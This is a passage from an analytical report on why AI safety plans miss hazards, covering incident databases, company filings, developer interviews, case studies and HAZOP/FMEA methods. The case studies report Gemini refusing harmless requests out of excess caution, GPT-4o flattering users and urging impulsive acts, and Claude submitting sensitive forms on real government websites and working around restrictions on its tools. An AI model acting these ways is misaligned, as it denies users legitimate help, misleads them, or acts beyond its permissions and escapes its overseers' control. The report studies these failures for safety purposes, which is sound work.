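The AI Incident Database has its own availability problem because it depends on journalism. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it therefore contains too many attention-grabbing incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that deepfake impersonations may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Problems that companies find during development may be under-reported because companies have little reason to publicise them.

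Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. A rise in the count could come from any of these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine.

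A rough calculation shows how much this matters for malicious use. Suppose that a case of malicious use is k times as likely to enter the database as any other incident. Its corrected share would be:

**Corrected share = (22.4 / k) / (22.4 / k + 77.6)**

A k of about 1.45 would lower the corrected share to the researchers' 16.6%, so a modest reporting bias could explain the researchers' whole gap. Lowering the share to the developers' 4.0% would require a k of about 7. That is a large bias, but newspapers have shown larger ones. The Eugene newspaper described in the previous section was about 250 times as likely to report a given homicide as a given death from stroke.

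Even a database with no reporting bias would not measure total harm, because one entry can cover a single event or thousands, and a table of percentages counts every entry equally. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

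Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann gives the examples of companion chatbots that damage human relationships and students who learn less because they rely on AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. All its incidents reached the databases through journalists, lawyers, regulators or platforms, so none includes a child's own account.

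The database is therefore better at exposing gaps in a hazard list than at showing that a list is too long. Its 128 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are enough to show that a team building a voice generator should consider fraud. The small number of entries about lost jobs or dependency is not a good reason for any team to delete those hazards.

### Companies and their own incidents

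Rao and colleagues compared developers as a group with incidents as a group. A stricter test is whether the company responsible for an incident had foreseen that kind of harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closer to this test by using filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be legally liable for misleading statements.

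The researchers matched incidents from three public databases to the filings of 328 companies that provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and their classifications closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. Of the incidents, 1,901 had filings from both before and after the event.

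The company had already disclosed that type of risk in 852 of these cases, or 45%. In only 99 of the other 1,049 did it disclose the risk in its next regular filing or report the incident separately. In the remaining 950 cases, half the total, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. For example, a change to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in either its earlier or its later filing.

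These results depend on how closely a filing has to match an incident. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of undisclosed incidents falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, it falls to 26%. But almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A sentence like that would be little use to someone writing tests.

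Filings are written for investors, and a company can fix a problem without mentioning it there. But when an incident caused a type of harm that a company had not listed as a risk, the company added it to its next filing less than a tenth of the time. These harms had often occurred in public, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the omissions. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose the risks they face themselves and leave out harms to people who cannot easily hold them to account.

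### What developers of AI agents worry about

Filings and model cards don't show how a team decided what to include. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them worked on AI agents and had some experience of dealing with the risks. AI agents are systems that use tools and carry out several steps towards a goal with limited supervision.

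Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that most concerned them for their product from a list of eight that included privacy, reliability, fairness and accountability. They then rated the relevance of various risks under those principles. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, they discussed recent team conversations about risk and ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant. They also drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The researchers coded the transcripts and counted how many developers raised each concern.

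| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, made worse by long tasks | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the agent's tools and data | 10 |
| Breaking rules about what the agent may do | 8 |
| Behaviour that developers cannot reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |
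| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

Nearly all of these would make the product work badly or stop a customer from buying it. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs. Even the worries about leaks mainly concerned company repositories and customer data.

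The interview method probably exaggerated this pattern. Developers rated risks only under the three principles they had chosen, so someone who did not pick "human, social and environmental wellbeing" never rated the effect on jobs. The sample came from one company and favoured people who already worked on risk. A less experienced group might well have named fewer hazards.

Nine of the 35 said agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement. They extrapolated from older AI systems or taught themselves. One complained that few senior colleagues had built an agent and that "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". Another eight had trouble separating real risks from hype about what agents could do.

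Other developers knew about a risk and set it aside. The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 of the 35 mentioned. Each safeguard adds parts to an already complicated system and needs maintenance as new attacks appear. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for the risk, because another team had built the component at fault or because they did not see the risk as part of their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulation as someone else's concern. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent less capable, ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine lack of time.

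Some developers gave a risk higher priority, rather than lower, because nobody fully understood how to prevent it. They gave lower priority to risks that looked easy to fix. This makes sense for dividing up research time, but someone still has to schedule the easy fixes.

### Lack of awareness and lack of incentive

A hazard can be missing from a list because nobody on the team knows about it, or because someone knows but has no incentive to add it. At the pharmacy chain from the earlier sections, an engineer might not realise that the assistant could reorder a medicine the doctor has stopped. Another might realise it but say nothing, because the prescription records belong to a different team and raising the problem would delay the launch. Either way, the hazard is left off the list and the product isn't tested for it. A longer checklist could help the first engineer notice the hazard, but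 it would do little to get the second to report it.

Lee and colleagues found both problems and a third, lack of ability. Of the 35 developers, 13 said that mature safeguards for agents did not yet exist. These counts cannot show which problem matters most, because they record how many developers mentioned each problem in an interview, not how many hazards developers left off their lists because of it.

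The best evidence for lack of awareness comes from comparing the risks people volunteer with those they recognise. Only 5 of the 18 developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed raised malicious use without prompting, but in a separate survey that named it, 87% of respondents rated it very or extremely important. This fits the fault-tree finding that people give a danger more weight once they see it named. However, the two groups were different people, and at least 78% of survey respondents rated each of the eight listed concerns very or extremely important. Rating a risk as important also takes little effort, so the result does not show that these developers would have spent a week testing for it.

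The blank model cards suggest that asking developers about risks is often not enough to get an answer. The Hugging Face template includes a question about risks, and more than 50,000 cards still contain that question with no answer. Some of those developers may have had nothing to report, but for someone who gives away a slightly modified model, writing a careful risk section takes time and brings little reward.

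Ignorance is also an unlikely reason for developers to overlook malicious use. Deepfakes have been in the news for years, and Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied. If developers listed the hazards they remembered from the news, fraud should appear often on their cards. They may instead recall what they meet in their own work, mostly models giving wrong or biased answers during tests. That would still be availability bias, but caused by daily testing. They may also regard fraud as the fault of the user who commits it.

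Incentives affect who suffers from these omissions. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a fake video. Those people are not customers, so the harm to them may never show up in the accuracy and user adoption measures that the IBM developers used to rank risks.

Developers who have no incentive to address a problem may also be unaware of it, because people rarely investigate a problem they consider someone else's. An engineer at the pharmacy chain who thinks of prescription records as another team's responsibility may never open one, and so never learn that some still list medicines the doctor stopped months ago.

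## Releases whose safety plans missed a harm

Detailed accounts of single releases can show how a safety plan missed a particular harm, especially when the writers had access to internal records. Model cards, filings and interviews show which harms developers list, but not how a plan missed one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published such accounts about their own products, and US government investigators wrote one about a self-driving car.

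A safety plan can fail to address a harm for several reasons. At the pharmacy chain, the team might never consider that the assistant could reorder a stopped medicine. Someone might think of it but expect it to happen too rarely to matter. The team might agree that it matters but never write a test for it. A pharmacist who tries the assistant might object, and the product manager might launch anyway because customers liked the trial version. A single release can involve several of these failures.

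### GPT-3 and unexpected misuse

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent text. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, especially influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public, often about politics.

According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first built its usage rules and abuse detection around the risks that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

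OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but "didn't expect [them] to be so prevalent". It does not say which was true of the medical spam. However, it says its rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the model in a given time, were meant partly to curb spam. If those limits were in place from the start, OpenAI had anticipated spam but underestimated it.

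The company also misjudged how the hazard it had studied most would arise. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand, so a model that could produce such texts cheaply looked like the main danger. OpenAI therefore limited the length of GPT-3's output. After a pilot study of longer texts, it concluded that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By 2022 it thought that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw more people to it could be the greater risk. A length limit also wouldn't prevent the model from writing short advertisements for miracle pills.

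OpenAI had not identified the unexpected misuse when it wrote its policies, and it took longer to deal with some misuse when it had no clear policy. It limited the damage with measures that did not require identifying the hazard in advance, including starting with a small group of users and reviewing what customers planned to build.

OpenAI gives no counts for each type of misuse, so we cannot conclude from its account that the original priorities were wrong. The safeguards may have deterred people who wanted to run influence operations. A well-run influence operation is also harder to detect than spam advertising pills, and OpenAI could report only the misuse it detected.

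### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped it from producing images of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems it had seen in earlier image generators, including violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide. Someone who asked for football players, for example, would probably want to see people of more than one ethnicity.

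Raghavan says two things went wrong. The tuning meant to make the model show a range of people did not account for requests that clearly called for something else, such as a picture of "a white veterinarian with a dog" or of people in a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some harmless requests. He calls the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

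In this case, the safeguard caused the harm, a risk ISO/IEC warn about. A test that measured only variety would have made the problem harder to see. If engineers had asked for a hundred pictures of football players and scored how varied the people were, stronger tuning would have kept raising the score. They would have needed separate requests that each specified a person or period to find out when the tuning had gone too far.

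Raghavan's statement that the tuning "failed to account for" these requests suggests that nobody thought of them, but it could also mean that the engineers knew about them and did not test them, or tested them and failed to fix the model. He does not describe the tests Google ran before launch. The excessive caution developed over time, so a test on launch day might not have found it.

A safety team's definition of harm determines whether these failures belong on its list. An inaccurate picture of a historical figure does not physically injure anyone, though Raghavan accepts that some of the images were offensive. A team that used the traditional definition could have foreseen the problem and left it to the people responsible for product quality.

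### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

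OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

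The update then went through several kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after long use | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Blocking safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No test tracked sycophancy |
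| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the update |

The A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, was a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably pushed the model towards flattery in training. Flattery could therefore improve a model's results in the test.

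OpenAI first missed sycophancy when it identified the risk but wrote no test for it. Staff had discussed the risk "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's written standard for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

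OpenAI had another chance to stop the update when the expert testers expressed doubts. It went ahead because the evaluations and the A/B test had favourable results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". But the testers' warning was vague. They sensed that something was wrong but did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

People's use of ChatGPT had also changed faster than the plan. OpenAI says many users had begun asking for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. A flattering answer may do little damage when someone asks about a poem, but it is more dangerous when they ask whether to stop taking medication.

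By Sunday, April 27, within days of the launch, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model had a problem its pre-launch review had missed. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI has added to its tests

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' judgement.

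The *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document OpenAI published in August 2025, includes a sycophancy evaluation in which lower scores are better. The most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the evaluation used the same grading method, the model may have learned partly to satisfy the grader, so the drop in real conversations is more reassuring than the test score.

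In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The emotional reliance test checks for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on both new tests.

These problems affect many people, even though they are a small percentage of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users the company reported in the spring. The tests also depend on difficult judgements. Clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

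More recent tests draw on real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test that used past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. OpenAI had the new model replace the last reply in each conversation with its own, then labelled the new replies automatically to estimate how often the model would break various content rules after release. This method can expose a model to situations that no tester would have invented, but the labels come from a list, so a harmful reply that fits none of them can go uncounted.

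The method predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety standard. Whether or not that decision was right, OpenAI had measured the problem and knowingly accepted it, which it did not do with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The GPT-5.6 card has no separate section on sycophancy, but it includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on past conversations, which could include sycophancy. It also has a mental health test with simulated users. In August 2026, OpenAI added its first evaluations specifically for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also has tests for teenagers and mental health, and tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users.

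OpenAI's tests are now much broader than the ones GPT-4o passed. But the company added several of them after harm had already reached users, so they provide little evidence of how well it would spot a new kind of harm before launch.

### Uber's car and the pedestrian

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data and interviewed Uber's staff.

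According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted where people and vehicles would go partly by assigning each one a likely goal. For example, it usually assigned a car in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

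Two weeks before the NTSB adopted its final report, Fortune (2019) quoted the agency as saying, more bluntly, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report shows that a second design choice mattered. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
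|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

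The software never identified her as a pedestrian, so a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have saved her unless the software had also kept a record of her earlier positions or recognised her correctly.

After the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car was also designed not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in such emergencies. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

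Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But crossing outside a crosswalk was not among the goals that the software assigned to pedestrians, so this hazard comes closest to being known but untested. The NTSB does not report whether Uber's engineers discussed the hazard or tested for it.

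An attentive operator is a general safeguard, like the pharmacist who approves every order. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had weakened this safeguard by going from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, and its managers rarely checked the in-car video of operators. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at monitoring an automated system as its failures become rarer.

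Uber had some warning of this problem too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. The NTSB concluded that the company did not adequately recognise the risk that operators would stop paying attention. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might interfere with its own. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

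The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. Correcting the assumption about crosswalks would have addressed only part of what the NTSB identified.

Uber has since changed its software so that it can predict that a pedestrian will cross at any point on the road, and so that it keeps an object's past positions when the object's label changes. Uber also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's safety systems on, went back to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention in real time.

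### Claude's actions on real websites

Uber's car hurt someone during a test, before any commercial launch. AI agents can also affect outsiders while a company is still testing them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real computer systems in ways the company had not intended. In some, Claude ran commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions on data or on one of its own tools.

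Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September 2026. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

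Developers mainly use evaluations to find out whether a model will be safe for customers. These cases show that the evaluation itself also needs a hazard list, which should include harm to the owners of any website the model can reach. A model with live web access can affect people who have nothing to do with the test, and Anthropic apparently overlooked this harm when it set the scope of its tests.

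Anthropic groups the cases by what Claude did, so the grouping does not show whether staff had failed to imagine these actions, thought them unlikely or expected the existing restrictions to prevent them. Cutting off web access blocks harmful actions on live sites in all three situations, whether or not anyone has listed them. It probably also makes the evaluations less like real use, so they may miss problems that appear only on live sites.

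### Which omissions availability bias could explain

Availability bias should explain why a team never thought of a hazard, or thought it was rare, better than it explains why a team did not act on a hazard it knew about.

| Omission | Kind | Fit with availability bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: misuse that OpenAI had not anticipated | Never thought of | Plausible |
| GPT-3: misuse that was more common than expected | Thought rare | Good |
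| Gemini: requests that did not call for a range of people | Probably never thought of | Plausible |
| GPT-4o: no launch test for sycophancy | Known but untested | Poor |
| GPT-4o: the testers' doubts | Flagged but overruled | Poor |
| Uber: people crossing outside crosswalks | Known but untested | Poor |
| Uber: operators who stopped paying attention | Thought rare | Possible |
| Claude: actions on real websites | Unclear | Unclear |

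GPT-3 is the best candidate for a safety plan biased by familiar examples. OpenAI's staff had spent years on influence operations, so those would have come to mind easily, and the company based its length limit on past cases. But putting political misuse first may also have been sensible, because manipulating an election could do far more damage than selling useless pills. A team with accurate estimates of frequency might still have started there. Severity does not explain why OpenAI underestimated how common other misuse would be, but a lack of data could explain it without any bias, because nobody had run a service quite like this before.

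Google's engineers guarded against failures they had seen in earlier image generators. The opposite failure, too much variety, may have been harder to imagine because it had no well-known examples. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others that end differently. But Raghavan does not describe the team's discussions, and a rushed schedule or a technical difficulty could also explain the failure.

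Ease of recall should have helped Uber, because its operators kept meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks. The engineers may have had fewer such memories, or may have looked at accident records instead. The stretch of road where the woman died had no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. Someone who relied on that record could have made the same mistake as the flood-plain managers who treated the largest recent flood as the worst one possible, though the NTSB does not say that Uber used the record this way. The NTSB reports that Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so perhaps nobody was responsible for telling the engineers about hazards the trainers knew of.

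Availability bias does not explain the GPT-4o case well. OpenAI's staff had already thought of sycophancy and written a standard against it, so more brainstorming would not have helped much. The company needed someone to turn the concern into a test, and a rule for what to do when testers had doubts but the metrics looked good.

The pruning bias demonstrated in the fault-tree experiments may partly explain the launch decision. OpenAI's managers had favourable test results, and the testers' unease was a sign of some other problem that those results did not show. The managers may have treated good scores on the listed tests as evidence about problems the tests did not cover. Commercial pressure to release an update that users liked could also have led to the launch, and OpenAI's account does not separate the two explanations.

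### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Warnings look clearer once people know what harm followed, so the fairest evidence is what a company knew or wrote down before the harm. Uber's training course and OpenAI's earlier discussions of sycophancy both meet this standard. Raghavan's remark that some requests should "clearly" not show a range of people is weaker evidence, because he wrote it after users had complained.

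The GPT-4o testers' doubts are especially easy to overrate. Suppose that a company prepares 40 updates, of which 4 have a serious fault. Testers feel uneasy about 3 of the faulty updates and 9 of the 36 sound ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a manager might ignore a warning:

**Chance of a serious fault, given a warning = 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%**

A warning makes a fault two and a half times as likely as the original 10%, yet three out of four warnings are still false alarms. Managers who remember mostly false alarms may get used to overruling them. That can still be a mistake, because the costs are unequal. If investigating a warning would prevent the harm, a delay is worthwhile whenever

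**chance of a fault × loss from releasing it > cost of the delay**

If a release has a 25% chance of being faulty, the company should delay it when a faulty release would do more than four times as much harm as the delay. That condition seems easy to meet for a personality update to a product with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI does not report how often its testers raised doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

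All these cases come from releases or tests that went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often narrow plans fail. Many teams have probably launched products with equally short hazard lists and caused no serious harm. Others may have listed the right hazard and prevented it, leaving no incident to explain. The sample also favours failures that were public enough to force a response and companies that chose to publish one. Except for the NTSB, the organisations that wrote the main accounts were describing their own mistakes, and had reasons to present them as honest oversights that they had since corrected.

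A fairer study would choose a group of launches before anyone knew the results, collect each team's hazard list and test plan, and record the harms that followed over the next year or two. It could then compare how often listed and unlisted hazards caused harm, and count the launches in which a tester warned of a harm that did not occur.

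## Structured methods from engineering: HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

The safety plans at OpenAI, Google and Uber all missed harms. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have dealt with the same problem for decades. They divide a system into parts and ask the same questions about every part, including the ones nobody is worried about, rather than asking a group "what could go wrong?" and writing down the answers. If people mostly list the hazards that come to mind easily, this should help them find others.

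Three engineering methods for finding hazards could be applied to AI products. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each step of a process. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team works out how each component can fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback among the people and machines that control a system.

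The pharmacy assistant can show how they differ. Suppose that it handles repeat prescriptions in six steps:

1. The assistant confirms who the customer is.
2. It looks up the customer's prescription record.
3. It agrees with the customer which medicine to order.
4. It sends an order to the chain's order system.
5. A pharmacist approves or rejects the order.
6. A courier delivers the medicine.

This design and the entries and scores in the tables about it are invented to illustrate the methods.

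### HAZOP: guide words for every step

*HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015), a university textbook chapter, describes the procedure. The team picks a part of the process and writes down its design intention, or what should happen there. It then chooses a parameter, such as flow or temperature in a chemical plant, and combines it with a guide word to get a possible deviation. For example, "more" and "flow" become "high flow". The team records the causes and consequences of the deviation, checks whether existing protections are good enough and suggests improvements. It repeats this for every guide word, then for every parameter.

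The guide words have fixed meanings. According to Risky Thinking's *Guide Words*, a short online reference, "no" means the intended thing does not happen at all, and "other than" means something else completely replaces it. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time. Engineers designed HAZOP for industrial processes, but it can be used for other activities. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), includes examples from a broad range of applications.

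Here are five entries that the pharmacy team might produce.

| Step and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Updates to the record | Late | The record changes days after the doctor's decision | The doctor's surgery sends changes once a week | The customer receives a medicine the doctor has stopped |
| 3. Name of the medicine | Other than | The assistant selects a different medicine | Two medicines have similar names | The customer takes the wrong medicine |
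| 4. Number of orders | No | The assistant reports an order that it never sent | The order system was offline | The customer runs out of tablets |
| 4. Number of orders | More | The assistant sends the same order twice | Confirmation was slow, so the assistant tried again | The customer has a double supply and may take too much |
| 4. Time of the order | Early | The order goes out weeks before it is due | The customer asks for "the next one" just after a delivery | The doctor changes the dose, and the customer still has tablets of the old strength |

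Most of these failures are mundane. A slow confirmation message doesn't make a vivid story, so a team that brainstormed might never mention it. In a HAZOP, someone has to say what "more" would mean for the number of orders, and a duplicate order is an obvious answer.

The method also produces a lot of questions. With six steps, three parameters for each step and six guide words (no, more, less, other than, early and late), the team would have 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 combinations to consider, which would take more than three and a half hours at two minutes each. The real number would be lower because some combinations make no sense. Borrelli, for example, gives only two deviations for temperature, too high and too low.

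The guide words are fixed, but the team still has to think of the parameters. The first row of the table exists only because someone chose "updates to the record". If the team had chosen "speed of the lookup", "late" would have led it to consider a slow reply, and it would not have listed the problem with the stopped medicine. A HAZOP also takes the design intention as given. Step 2 is intended to look up the customer's record, and the assistant does that even when the record is wrong.

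Conversation is harder to analyse than ordering because it has no fixed steps. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP for a study of AI agents that write code inside AI companies. They decided against it because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intention, and does not assume that anyone is working against the process. The second limitation also matters for the pharmacy, because a thief who orders sedatives through someone else's account is not a deviation in the usual sense.

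Other guide words may suit AI better. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises to check whether people who make safety decisions understand the system they are deciding about. In one exercise, they have 90 minutes to look for unrecorded reasons to doubt the safety argument, without automated help. The exercise uses the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". For the pharmacist's approval, "assumed" might lead someone to ask whether the pharmacist and the assistant's developers each assume that the other has checked for stopped medicines.

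### FMEA: how each component can fail

A HAZOP follows a process, while an FMEA usually starts from a list of components. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method in which the team considers every component failure and predicts its impact. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide the work into seven steps. The team lists what each component has to do, then the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, it identifies the effect and scores its severity, identifies the cause and scores how often it is likely to occur, and identifies existing controls and scores how likely they are to detect the failure. All three scores run from 1 to 10. The team multiplies them and deals with the failures that have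 the highest totals first:

**Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection**

A higher detection score normally means that a failure is harder to detect, although the name suggests the opposite. In the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which uses FMEA to make exams fairer, 1 means that people are almost certain to detect a failure and 10 means that detection is almost impossible. Rismani and colleagues reverse the scale, giving 10 to the failures most likely to be detected. A team that multiplied scores from their version would rank the failures that are hardest to notice lower on its list.

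The components of the pharmacy team's system might include the language model, the record lookup, the reply filter, the order system and the pharmacist's approval screen. Using the usual detection scale, two rows of the team's table could look like this.

| | Order system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Sends the order to the wrong branch | Selects a medicine with a similar name |
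| Effect | The customer collects the tablets a day late | The customer takes the wrong medicine |
| Cause | The customer's preferred branch is out of date | The customer misspells the name |
| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 7 | 2 |
| Detection | 4 | 4 |
| **Risk priority number** | **84** | **72** |

By these numbers, the team should fix the late collection before the wrong medicine, which could kill someone. If a colleague thought the pharmacist was slightly less likely to spot the wrong medicine and rated detection as 5 instead of 4, that error's number would rise to 90 and the team would fix it first.

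### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying such scores breaks the mathematical rules for ordinal scales.

Renumbering the severity categories can reverse the ranking. Suppose the team keeps its ten categories in the same order but numbers them 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, because it thinks each category is twice as bad as the one before. A severity of 3 becomes 4, and a severity of 9 becomes 256. The order system's number is now 4 × 7 × 4 = 112, and the language model's is 256 × 2 × 4 = 2,048. The risks are the same as before, but the wrong medicine has gone from slightly less urgent to about 18 times as urgent.

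Multiplication is valid in the first section's formula for remaining loss, where doubling the probability doubles the expected loss.

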